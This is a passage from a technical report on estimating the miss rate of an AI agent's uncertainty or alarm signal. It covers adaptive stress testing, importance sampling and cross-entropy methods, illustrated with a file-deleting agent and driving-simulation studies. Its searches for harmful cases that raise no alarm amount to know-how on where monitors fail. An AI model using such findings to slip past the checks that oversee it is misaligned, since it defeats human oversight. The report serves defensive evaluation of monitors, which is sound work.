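When the signal is random, a search for low values can find cases that raised no alarm only by luck. Suppose the signal raises an alarm 90% of the time on a harmful deletion. If the search tries 50 small variations of that deletion, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one raises no alarm. The tester should rerun each case the search finds with fresh random draws. If a case raises no alarm in 18 of 20 reruns, that points to a flaw in the signal. If it raises no alarm in only 2 of 20, the original miss was probably luck.

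### A worked example

Suppose a user asks the agent to clear old builds from a folder. The agent lists the folder, checks the files' ages and deletes the old ones, with one possible disturbance at each step. The alarm threshold is 0.5, and α, β₁ and β₂ are all 100. The probabilities are invented, and every disturbance counts towards the total, including the last.

| Run | Disturbance probabilities | Sum of logs | Outcome | Final penalty | Total reward |
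|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual happens | 0.97, 0.98, 0.95 | −0.1 | No harm | −200 | −200.1 |
| A colleague saves a report in the folder | 0.97, 0.02, 0.95 | −4.0 | Report deleted, signal 0.62 | −112 | −116.0 |
| A colleague saves a report, and a slow disk makes the agent reuse its old file list | 0.97, 0.02, 0.05 | −6.9 | Report deleted, signal 0.20 | 0 | −6.9 |
| A disk fault changes the dates of all the files | 0.97, 0.000001, 0.95 | −13.9 | Everything deleted, signal 0.10 | 0 | −13.9 |

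The run with the colleague's report but no slow disk is closer to the search's target than the uneventful run because it causes harm, although it still raises the alarm. The search can then look for a change that lowers the signal, and adding the slow disk does this.

The disk fault destroys more files and lowers the signal further, but it ranks below the slow disk because it is much less likely. The two mild disturbances, a saved report and a slow disk, occur together with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, while the single extreme disk fault has a probability of about 1 in a million. A search that rewarded only the amount of damage would have returned the disk fault first. A simple repair for the slow-disk case is to list the folder again just before deleting anything.

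### Unavoidable failures and repeated ones

Adaptive stress testing often returns failures that the system could not have prevented. In two of the three crossing scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. It also tends to keep returning the same kind of failure, because it can easily earn reward from small variations on one it has already found.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) changed the reward to deal with each problem. To exclude unavoidable collisions, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that say when a car should have braked or kept its distance. A collision counted only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward,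 the car had broken the rules in every collision, and in most, for more than a quarter of the run.

To get more variety, they gave a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those the search had already found. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, and the search returned 25 failures under each reward:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward with variety bonus |
|---|---|---|
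| Pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The two cars get too close | 0 | 6 |

The bonus revealed two types of failure that the ordinary search had missed, though pedestrians still caused most of the failures found. The two changes were tested separately, and combining them was left for later work.

An agent can face unavoidable failures too. If a user wrongly says that a folder contains nothing important, it may be impossible for the agent or its uncertainty signal to detect the mistake. A developer looking for failures to fix can leave such cases out, but they still count towards the miss rate m.

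Measuring variety is harder for an agent than for a car, since two runs with very different commands can fail for the same reason. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats two failures as the same type if one specific safeguard would catch both. "Be more careful" is too vague to count as a safeguard. For example, deleting a colleague's report and deleting a colleague's photographs are the same type of failure if listing the folder again would prevent both.

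### Faults in the simulator

A search will use any unrealistic feature of the simulator that makes failure easier. In the crossing study, the simulated pedestrians did not react to the car, so the search penalized walking into its path no more than walking across an empty road. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues acknowledge that real pedestrians may behave differently depending on where the car is.

Moss and colleagues found that many of their flight-path failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, which was possible but unlikely in their simulator. When they drew the same number of routes from a database of real aircraft routes, none failed. The simulated failures might still happen in reality, but this result is a good reason to check them. Similarly, a language model that simulates a software agent's file system might list a file that the agent has already deleted. The agent's next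 prediction would then be wrong only because of the simulator. The tester can catch such cases by replaying them with real tools on a disposable machine.

The simulator may also have no good probabilities for the disturbances. If a language model plays the user, the tester can compute the probability of each reply, but long replies get low probabilities because each extra word multiplies in another factor below 1. At an average probability of 0.3 per word, the negative log probability is about 6 for a 5-word reply and 60 for a 50-word reply. A search that uses this as its penalty would choose short replies however often real users write long ones. A better approach is to estimate from logs how often users confirm, correct or ignore a question, base the penalty only on the probability of that choice, and sample the wording from the model.

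Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, dropped the probabilities. Their search controlled the eight cars nearest to a self-driving car, each with five possible actions that could depend on what the others did. They trained a classifier on people's judgements of which moments looked dangerous and rewarded the search for reaching them. In one of two test set-ups, this raised the median share of unsafe moments in a failing run from 21% to 32%. Without the probabilities, the search no longer prefers likely failures, so it may return ones that would almost never happen.

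### Searches guided by language models

Random changes work well for accelerations and sensor noise, but they mostly turn a written request into nonsense. A language model can suggest plausible requests and situations instead. In *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024) give a language model an existing scenario and earlier test results, ask for a harder version, run it, and feed the outcome back. On five benchmarks, this method found more critical scenarios than the baseline methods and kept them diverse.

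Xu and colleagues also found that language models are poor at fine adjustments. A model asked for a number between 0 and 100 tends to give a round number such as 50 rather than 51.7. They therefore switch to small random changes once a scenario looks promising. They choose starting scenarios partly by sensitivity, which is the change in the system's score divided by the size of a small random change to the scenario. Someone testing uncertainty signals could similarly start from harmful cases where a small change turns the alarm off.

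Other methods combine a language model with tree search. In *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), one model adds distracting text based on each wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and the search then expands the versions that another model gets wrong most often. The added text doesn't change the correct answers, but it lowered the performance of mainstream models by an average of more than 45%. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates questions with verified answers and directs its tree search towards little-explored areas that often produce failures.

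These methods suit a file-handling agent because a language model can invent a test case in which a folder called "old_backup" is really a link to live data. But they search for wrong answers or failed tasks, so a tester would have to narrow the target to failures that raise no alarm. The model's suggestions also come without the probability of each case occurring in deployment. Xu and colleagues note that language models favour common patterns in text, so they may never suggest an unusual failure.

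### Stress tests of perception systems and monitors

Some researchers have stress-tested the parts of a system that interpret or predict the world. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to search for failures in software that tracks objects and predicts their paths from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The search added simulated rain, fog and snow to recorded driving scenes, and found likely failures with smaller disturbances than the baseline methods needed. It looked for errors in tracking or prediction, but did not require that they occur without a warning.

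Studies of monitors measure missing warnings, but usually on fixed or random test cases. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that rejects images in which an object detector is likely to overlook a person. Among the images it accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people, up from 64.3% without a monitor. On harder images, with the alarm threshold unchanged, the figure was 71.4% for bad weather and 11.9% for tattoos of people. These figures measure how often the detector fails when there is no alarm. They can differ greatly from the miss rate, which is how often there is no alarm when the detector fails.

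Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a miss rate in *Dual Stress*. They drove a simulated car through 2,000 random traffic scenarios with two warning systems, one based on distances and speeds and the other on how hard the car's controller was working to stay safe. In 309 collisions, braking could still have helped after the run started. The distance-based system gave no timely warning in 163 of these, the effort-based system in 96, and both failed in 78. In all 78, an alarm went off, but typically 0.05 seconds after the last moment to brake.

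The combined miss rate was therefore 78 out of 309, or 25%. This is a valid estimate for the researchers' mix of scenarios because they drew the scenarios at random. Random sampling was practical because collisions were common, at 316 in 2,000 runs.

### Why the number of failures found is not a rate

Developers can work on fixing a missed misprediction that still occurs on replay, but how many a search finds depends mostly on the search method. Moss and colleagues ran the same flight-path predictor 5,000 times with each of four methods. Real routes produced 0 failures, direct sampling from the simulator produced 5, the cross-entropy method, which gradually shifts its sampling towards failures, produced 24, and adaptive stress testing produced 4,394. Simple counting gives a failure rate for the simulator's distribution only with direct sampling, and that estimate of 0.1% is very rough because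 it is based on five failures. The 88% rate from adaptive stress testing mainly reflects the search returning to failures it had already found, and Moss and colleagues note that some of the failures may differ only slightly.

The number of failures found can also depend on the search's settings. Corso, Du and colleagues found 25 failures with both rewards because they had set 25 as the maximum. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) found different failure rates for the same agents depending on how it updated the learned failure predictor that chose its tests.

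The probability of a found case still gives a lower limit, though often a very low one. In the worked example, the saved report and slow disk occur together in about 0.097% of clean-up requests. If 1% of all requests are clean-up requests, this case accounts for about 0.1 missed mispredictions per 10,000 episodes, compared with a true figure of 3.04 in the running example. As Koren and colleagues acknowledge, the search may also return a failure that isn't the most likely one. For the same reason, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the signal is reliable.

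Statistical tests can remain valid when a tester chooses each case after seeing earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops such tests and tries them on a question-answering system with artificial faults. Adaptive auditors detected the faults much more often than auditors who fixed their samples in advance. These tests can show that a system does badly on some group of cases, but calculating a miss rate also requires knowing how common that group is in deployment.

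To estimate a rate from skewed samples, the tester has to divide each case's deployment probability by the probability that the test procedure would draw it. Tree search doesn't provide the second probability, because it picks most branches by a fixed rule that depends on every earlier run. A neural-network solver draws its disturbances from a known distribution, but that distribution changes throughout training. If the tester stops training and records the probability of each new draw, the network can serve as a test distribution q, provided it still gives some probability to every kind of harmful misprediction, including those that raise an alarm.

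## Reweighting a skewed test set into a miss rate

Importance sampling turns the results of a skewed test into a miss rate by giving each test case a weight equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. If stale-state episodes make up 0.1% of episodes in deployment but a third of those in the test, each gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.333 = 0.003.

### The importance-sampling identity

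Write x for one complete episode, and let miss(x) be 1 if the episode contains a missed misprediction and 0 otherwise. The probability of a missed misprediction in deployment is a sum over all possible episodes. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P(missed) = Σ p(x) × miss(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × miss(x)

The expression on the right is the average of w(x) × miss(x) over episodes drawn from q, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x) is the weight. A tester can therefore draw n episodes from q, add up the weights of those that contain a missed misprediction, and divide by n. Beck and Zuev show that this estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true probability. If q equals p, every weight is 1 and the method becomes direct sampling.

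Computing a weight might seem to require the probability of everything that happens in an episode, but much of it usually cancels. If the tester changes only how often each situation comes up, the agent's actions and the environment's responses have the same probabilities under p and q. What remains is

w = p(s) / q(s)

where s is the situation. The tester then needs only the share of each situation in real use and its share in the test.

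For a single event such as a missed misprediction, the perfect test distribution draws only cases of that event, in proportion to their probability in deployment. Every weight then equals P(missed), so one run gives the exact answer. Beck and Zuev point out that nobody can use this distribution in practice, because setting it up requires the probability the tester wants to find. It is still a useful guide, because a good test distribution also draws the relevant cases often and gives them similar weights.

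### Coverage

The identity fails if some missed misprediction has positive probability in deployment but zero probability in the test. To estimate P(missed), the test distribution therefore has to cover, or give positive probability to, every missed misprediction that can occur in deployment. To estimate the miss rate m, it also has to cover every harmful misprediction that raised an alarm, since these count in the denominator. Owen (2018) makes the general point in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that a ratio needs coverage even where the numerator is zero. The test can leave out harmless episodes, which add nothing to either sum.

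In the running example, a test without routine tasks would break this rule. Ambiguous requests and stale state together cause 4.80 harmful episodes per 10,000, of which the signal misses 2.94. The estimated miss rate would converge to 2.94 / 4.80 = 0.61 instead of the true 0.525, however many episodes the tester ran.

Coverage can formally hold and still be too weak to give a reliable estimate. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) consider failures that lie in two separate regions, with a test distribution centred on one of them. Occasionally a draw will land in the other region. Because the test distribution was so unlikely to produce that draw, its weight can be enormous, which makes the error of the estimate very large.

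The same thing can happen with a single quantity, such as a network delay. Suppose the delay follows a bell curve in deployment and the tester draws it from a narrower bell curve with the same centre. The narrower curve is positive everywhere, so coverage holds. But *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which the average squared weight is infinite, and a test curve with half the deployment variance or less meets it. If harm occurs at extreme delays, the estimate then has infinite variance too. Drawing from a wider curve is much safer, because no weight can exceed 2 when the test curve has twice the deployment standard deviation.

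### Dividing one weighted sum by another

The miss rate is P(missed) / P(harm), so the tester estimates both from the same test and divides:

estimated m = (sum of the weights of missed mispredictions) / (sum of the weights of all harmful mispredictions)

The number of runs, n, cancels, and so does any constant factor in the weights. The tester therefore only needs to know p and q up to a constant factor. Statisticians call this a ratio estimator, or self-normalised importance sampling.

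Each sum divided by n is unbiased, but their ratio is not. Dividing by a number that is 50% too small doubles the result, while dividing by one that is 50% too large reduces it by only a third, so errors in the denominator don't average out. *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), a paper on simulating noise in quantum computers, derives an approximate formula for the bias of such ratios. For a miss rate it becomes

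bias ≈ average of w² × (m × harm − miss) / (n × P(harm)²)

where the average is over episodes drawn from q, and harm is 1 for a harmful misprediction and 0 otherwise. The bias shrinks as 1/n, while the standard error shrinks as 1/√n. With a hundred times as many runs, the bias falls by a factor of 100 and the standard error by a factor of 10. In a large test the bias is therefore usually too small to matter. Deligiannidis and colleagues warn that it can still matter when the estimates feed into a further calculation. Averaging the miss rates from many small tests is one such case, because the average keeps the bias of a small test. It is better to add up the weights from all the tests and divide once.

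To derive the variance, write A and B for the two sums after dividing each by n. The error in the estimate is

estimated m − m = (A − mB) / B

In a large test, B is close to P(harm), so the tester can replace the B underneath with that constant. This is the delta method, which treats a curved function as a straight line near the true value. What remains is an average of w × (miss − m × harm), and its variance is easy to write down:

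variance of the estimated m ≈ average of w² × (miss − m × harm)² / (n × P(harm)²)

Inside the average, a missed misprediction contributes w²(1 − m)², a caught one contributes w²m², and a harmless episode contributes nothing. If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to m(1 − m) / (n × P(harm)), the result Marchant and Rubinstein derived for direct sampling. To calculate a standard error from the test, the tester sums w² × (miss − estimated m)² over the harmful cases, takes the square root, and divides by the sum of those cases' weights.

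### A thousand runs of each type

Suppose a tester runs the file-handling agent 1,000 times on each of the three kinds of situation in the running example. Each kind makes up a third of the test, so the weights are 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, each divided by one third. The table shows what the tester should expect on average.

| Situation | Weight | Harmful cases | Missed cases | Weight of harmful cases | Weight of missed cases |
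|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2.97 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.297 | 0.030 |
| Ambiguous | 0.027 | 20 | 6 | 0.540 | 0.162 |
| Stale state | 0.003 | 300 | 240 | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| Total | | 320.1 | 246.01 | 1.737 | 0.912 |

The test should produce about 320 harmful cases, whereas 3,000 episodes of direct sampling would produce fewer than two. The raw share of misses is 246.01 / 320.1 = 0.77, which is too high because stale state dominates the test. Weighting the cases gives the true miss rate, 0.912 / 1.737 = 0.525. Dividing the weighted totals, 0.912 and 1.737, by 3,000 gives the true probabilities of a missed misprediction (3.04 per 10,000) and of harm (5.79 per 10,000).

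These are averages over many repetitions, though, and an average of 0.1 harmful routine cases means that a single test will usually contain none. The next table shows what the tester would report in that case, assuming that the other two types produce exactly their expected numbers.

| Harmful routine cases in the test | Chance | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.61 |
| One, caught by the alarm | 8% | 0.20 |
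| One, missed by the alarm | 0.9% | 0.87 |

None of these estimates is close to 0.525. A single routine case has the same weight as 990 stale-state cases, so it can outweigh everything else in the test. Bai and colleagues describe this problem, and here the neglected region is routine tasks.

In the 90% of tests with no harmful routine case, the tester gets little warning of how imprecise the estimate is. The standard error calculated from the test is about 0.05, which gives a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.71 that only just includes the true value. The variance formula with the true rates gives a standard error of 0.28. Routine runs contribute 98% of that variance, but the tester's calculation omits their contribution because the test contains no harmful routine cases.

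The large-sample formulas aren't accurate for such a small test either. The estimate averages about 0.58 over all possible outcomes, so its bias is about 0.06, while the bias formula gives 0.13. The spread of the estimates is about 0.13, while the formula gives 0.28. Averaging the miss rates from 100 such tests would still give about 0.58, but adding up the weights from all 100 tests and dividing once would reduce the bias to about 0.001.

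Owen describes a similar failure in estimating the probability that a project takes more than 70 days. The project has ten tasks of random length and takes 18 days on average. Owen first made every task four times as long on average and ran 10,000 simulations. One simulation received 43% of the weight, and the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative, was 4.9. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, Owen estimated the probability at 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1% of that figure. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with direct sampling.

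### Spending more runs on routine tasks

The obvious fix for the file-handling agent is to run many more routine tasks. With 100,000 routine runs and 1,000 of each other type, the tester should expect ten harmful routine cases and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting none. One extra caught routine case now changes the estimate by about 0.01. The standard error is 0.047, compared with 0.065 for direct sampling with the same 102,000 runs, and the bias is only about 0.002.

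A different split of the 102,000 runs does better. The variance is smallest when the number of runs for each type is proportional to

share of use × standard deviation of (miss − m × harm) within that type

When harm is rare, this standard deviation is roughly proportional to the square root of the probability of harm. Routine tasks cause harm in only 1 in 10,000 runs, but the square root of that is 1 in 100, and routine tasks make up 99% of use, so they still need most of the runs. Marchant and Rubinstein derived almost the same rule for choosing which items in a fixed pool to label, when the labels aren't yet known. Similarly, a tester can choose the situation but not whether the agent will do harm in it.

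| Test of 102,000 runs | Routine | Ambiguous | Stale state | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 100,980 | 918 | 102 | 0.065 |
| First repair | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| Best split | 86,800 | 10,900 | 4,300 | 0.033 |

The best split depends on the harm and miss rates, which the tester doesn't know in advance, but a rough guess from a small trial is good enough. A split of 80,000, 12,000 and 10,000 also gives a standard error of 0.033.

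Direct sampling would need about 400,000 runs to reach the same precision, so the best split cuts the number of runs by three quarters. This gain is modest next to Owen's factor of 1,200 because the tester has changed only the mix of situations, whereas Owen changed what caused the delays. Harm is still as rare within routine tasks as it was before. The 86,800 routine runs produce only about nine harmful cases and account for 85% of the remaining variance. If the tester could draw only harmful cases, about 230 of them would give the same precision as all 102,000 runs.

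The tester can get a more precise estimate by finding out which routine tasks are dangerous. Suppose 90% of the harm in routine tasks comes from the 1% of them in which a command uses a variable that might be empty. The tester could treat these tasks as a fourth type and run them more often. If these tasks have the same miss rate as other routine tasks, the best split of 102,000 runs would give a standard error of 0.016, half the previous figure. Most runs would still go to tasks that rarely cause harm, because leaving them out would break coverage.

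### The best test distribution for a miss rate

Choosing situations is only an indirect way of choosing harmful cases. Suppose instead that a tester could draw any kind of case directly. The variance formula depends on the average of the square of w × |miss − m × harm|. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, and the two are equal only when the quantity is the same for every case drawn. The best test distribution therefore draws each case with a probability proportional to

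p(x) × |miss − m × harm|

Branchini and Elvira (2024), in *Generalizing Self-Normalized Importance Sampling with Couplings*, trace the general form of this result to Tim Hesterberg's 1988 thesis. For a miss rate, it has a simple meaning. The factor after p(x) is 1 − m for a missed misprediction, m for a caught one and 0 for a harmless episode. Adding up over all cases of each kind gives

missed: P(harm) × m × (1 − m)

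caught: P(harm) × (1 − m) × m

The two totals are equal, so half of the cases drawn should be misses and half should be caught, whatever the true miss rate. The variance is then

4m²(1 − m)² / n

where n is the number of cases drawn, all of them harmful. If the tester instead drew harmful cases in the proportions in which they occur in deployment, the variance would be m(1 − m) / n. At m = 0.05, the balanced test has 5.3 times less variance. The table shows how many harmful cases each test needs for a standard error of one fifth of m.

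| True miss rate | Natural proportions | Half missed, half caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 475 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 2,475 | 98 |

With a balanced test, the number never exceeds 100, however good the signal is. Balancing gains almost nothing for the signal in the running example, because slightly over half of the harmful cases are already misses.

A tester can't set up this distribution exactly, because that requires knowing m and knowing before each run whether the agent will do harm and whether the alarm will go off. But a tester can favour situations that are likely to cause harm and choose them so that misses and caught cases turn up in similar numbers. This means adding situations where the signal tends to fail if it is a good signal, or situations where it works if it is a bad one.

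Existing software may not target the best distribution for estimating a ratio. *Towards Adaptive Self-Normalized Importance Samplers* (2025) notes that this distribution is almost always overlooked in research on adaptive importance sampling, where a program improves the test distribution as results come in. This can seriously distort a miss rate estimate, because a program designed to estimate P(missed) will, if it works well, move towards the ideal distribution for that probability alone, which draws only misses.

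### Test sets that contain only misses

If every harmful case in the test is a miss, the misses have the same total weight as all the harmful cases, so the estimated miss rate is 1 whatever the weights are and however many cases the test contains. The estimate is the same for a signal that misses 1% of harmful mispredictions as for one that misses 99%. Weights can correct for drawing caught cases too rarely only if the test contains some caught cases.

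Searching for harmful mispredictions that the uncertainty signal misses produces this sort of skewed test set, and it may also concentrate on the wrong misses for estimating a miss rate. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) compares sampling to find a rare event quickly with sampling to estimate its probability. Its search favours the most likely individual sequences, while estimation needs the sequences that together carry most of the probability.

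A test that contains almost only misses is nearly as bad. If a share c of the harmful cases drawn are misses, and the tester draws misses and caught cases each in proportion to their probability in deployment, the variance is

m²(1 − m)² / (n × c × (1 − c))

This is smallest when c is one half. For a true miss rate of 0.05 and 100 harmful cases, it gives the following standard errors.

| Share of cases that are misses | Standard error | Chance of no caught case |
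|---|---|---|
| 5% (natural proportions) | 0.022 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.0095 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.016 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.048 | 37% |

At 90%, the test is still better than one with natural proportions. At 99%, more than a third of tests contain no caught case and give a miss rate of 1, so the standard error in the table no longer describes the likely error well.

One way to get both kinds of case is to run two tests, one aimed at misses and the other at harmful mispredictions that raised an alarm. The tester estimates the probability of each and combines them:

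estimated m = P(missed) / (P(missed) + P(caught))

For a yes-or-no quantity such as a miss, the method in Owen (2025), *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, amounts to using two separate test distributions, each to estimate one probability. An estimate from a single distribution can't have a variance below 4m²(1 − m)² / n, but an estimate from two can, and its error is close to zero when each distribution is nearly perfect for its probability. Branchini and Elvira cite earlier work on other problems in which methods with separate samples had much smaller errors than even the best single distribution.

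If the two tests are independent, the delta method gives

standard error of the estimated m ≈ m(1 − m) × √(r₁² + r₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the relative errors of the two probabilities. With a relative error of 10% in each, the standard error is 0.035 when m is 0.5 and 0.007 when m is 0.05. A tester can therefore use methods designed for a single failure probability, including those from driving simulation, by applying them twice.

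However, the two tests need weights on the same scale. An error that multiplies every weight by the same factor cancels when both sums come from one test, but not when they come from separate tests. If a mistake doubled every weight in the test aimed at misses, a true miss rate of 0.05 would come out as 0.095. Owen's paper also leaves open how to find the two distributions in practice.

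## Choosing the test distribution: methods from driving simulation

A tester rarely knows in advance which situations are harmful. People who test self-driving cars have the same problem, and many of their methods solve it by running tests in batches, finding which runs in each batch came closest to danger, and shifting the next batch towards those.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method needs three things: a graded danger score (a number that shows how close a run came to harm), the deployment probability of each disturbance, and a family of test distributions that the tester can adjust. It works like this:

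1. Draw a batch of runs from the current test distribution.
2. Keep the worst fraction, such as the 10% with the highest danger scores. The lowest score among them is the cutoff.
3. Refit the test distribution to the kept runs, weighting each by p/q.
4. Repeat until the cutoff reaches the level at which harm occurs.
5. Draw fresh runs from the final distribution and use their weights to estimate the probability of harm.

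Step 3 refits q by maximising the sum of weight × log q(x) over the kept runs. If q is a bell curve of fixed width, this means moving its centre to the weighted average of the kept runs.

Suppose an agent decides which files are old enough to delete by comparing their dates with the computer's clock. If the clock is ahead, files look older than they are. In deployment, the clock error x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent deletes recent files when x is above 4. This happens in about 32 of every million runs. The danger score is x, and each batch has 1,000 runs. The table shows the expected results for these invented numbers.

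| Round | Centre of test distribution | Harmful runs | Cutoff | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 12 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 247 | 4 | 4.23 |

The first round will almost certainly contain no harmful runs, but its worst 100 runs still show which way to shift the test distribution. By the third round, the worst 100 runs are all above 4.6. The tester then sets the cutoff at 4, keeps every harmful run, refits the distribution once more and stops.

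The weights in step 3 keep the test distribution close to the dangerous cases that are most likely in deployment. In round 2, a run at 3.04 gets more than five times the weight of a run at 4. Without weights, the new centre would be 3.51 instead of 3.32.

About 59% of runs from the final distribution are harmful. The tester needs about 450 runs from this distribution to estimate the probability of harm with a relative error of 10%, or 3,450 runs including the three learning rounds. Direct sampling would need about 3.2 million.

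This example is unusually easy because it has only one disturbance. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2012) uses one multiplier for each type of event, which keeps the number of adjustable quantities small in larger systems. For a file-handling agent, the multipliers could set how often the network fails, the disk is slow or another program saves a file. The paper's version of the method uses pass or fail instead of a graded score, so it has to start from a distribution that already produces at least a few failures.

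### A second dangerous region

Now suppose a slow clock is also dangerous. When x is below −4, new files have dates in the future, and a bug in the agent's script makes them look very old. The true probability of harm doubles to about 63 in a million.

The cross-entropy method would still give an estimate of about 32 in a million. The danger score measured only how fast the clock was, so every round moved the test distribution away from slow clocks. The final distribution gives x below −4 about once in 10¹⁶ runs. No real test would draw such a case, although coverage formally holds. The reported standard error would be small, and repeating the whole procedure would give nearly the same wrong answer. Jégourel and colleagues warn that a test distribution that reaches only some of the failing paths can produce gross errors and overconfidence.

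A score that counted both directions wouldn't be enough to fix this. Because the worst runs would lie on both sides, their average would stay near zero, so a single bell curve of fixed width would hardly move. The tester would need either a wider curve or two separate curves.

The same thing happens in simulators. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested a controller designed to keep a pendulum upright. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Over ten trials it underestimated the failure probability by 54% on average, with a reported spread of only 5 percentage points.

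### Mixing in the deployment distribution

A common safeguard is to draw some of the test cases from the deployment distribution. If that share is 10% and the rest come from a learned distribution g, then

q(x) = 0.9 × g(x) + 0.1 × p(x)

Since q(x) is never smaller than 0.1 × p(x), no weight can exceed 10:

w(x) = p(x) / (0.9 × g(x) + 0.1 × p(x)) ≤ p(x) / (0.1 × p(x)) = 10

Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. It does little harm where g already works well, because q is at least 0.9 × g there, so weights rise by at most a ninth. In the clock example, it cuts the weight of a run at x = −4 from over 100 billion to 10.

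However, capping the weights doesn't help the tester find the second region. In a test of 10,000 runs, about 1,000 come from the deployment distribution, and the chance that any of them has x below −4 is about 3%. If one does, its weight of 10 adds 0.001 to the estimated probability of harm, which is about 16 times the true total. In a region that g rarely samples, the test is only as accurate as direct sampling with a tenth of the runs.

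Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the cap to prove an upper limit on the failure probability. Standard limits for yes-or-no results don't apply to weighted ones. The new limit adds two terms to the weighted average, one for the spread of the results and one proportional to the largest possible weight:

7 × ln(2/β) × largest weight / (3 × (N − 1))

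Here N is the number of runs and 1 − β is the confidence level. With 10,000 runs, 95% confidence and a largest weight of 10, this term alone is 0.0086. That is 15 times the frequency of harm in the running example, so the guarantee would need far more runs to be of much use for harm this rare.

The method worked well for a car braking behind another car, where failures had a probability of about 0.0085 and lay in one small region. The gain was much smaller for a simulated quadrotor. With a million runs, the method gave a limit of 0.0138 and direct sampling gave 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137. The learned model of the dangerous region missed some failures, so Dietrich and colleagues drew 85% of the runs from the deployment distribution.

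### The 2018 study of a whole driving system

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system in 2018. The car shared a simulated highway with five others, and the test distribution covered about 500 quantities: the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and the 404 network weights that determined how the other drivers behaved. The deployment distribution came from the traffic recordings and assumptions about starting conditions described earlier.

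In each of 100 rounds, the researchers ran 5,000 simulations, fitted a new distribution to the most dangerous 1%, and moved the test distribution 80% of the way to it. They also limited how far the test distribution could move, to keep the weights numerically stable and the simulated drivers realistic. Under the learned distribution, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

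The study reports a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over direct sampling. This figure counts how many more dangerous runs the method produced, so it isn't necessarily the gain in precision. For a car that used laser measurements instead of a camera, the study gives these estimates of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors:

| Threshold for danger (time to collision) | Direct sampling, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Direct sampling, 100,000 runs |
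|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The gain is largest for the rarest events and disappears by 0.20 seconds. The table also leaves out the 500,000 learning runs. If all 600,000 runs had used direct sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate.

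The result for the camera-based car is more convincing, because the learning took only 20,000 runs. At the lowest threshold, 50,000 further runs gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 per million for 50,000 runs of direct sampling. Counting the learning runs, direct sampling would need about 4.6 times as many runs to reach the same standard error.

The cross-entropy estimate was lower than the direct one in seven of the eight comparisons across the two cars. This could be chance, since the four thresholds for each car share the same runs, but an overlooked dangerous region would produce the same pattern.

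### Learning from weaker agents

The cross-entropy method works poorly when a run can only pass or fail. If no run in the first batch causes harm, every run has the same score, so the worst 10% includes the whole batch and the refit returns the starting distribution.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, dealt with this problem by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Their hardest case was a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it typically fell only once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to learn what made it fall, but it had fallen much more often earlier in training. The researchers trained a neural network on records from that earlier training to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. They did the same for a simulated racing car, with the shape of the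 track as the starting condition.

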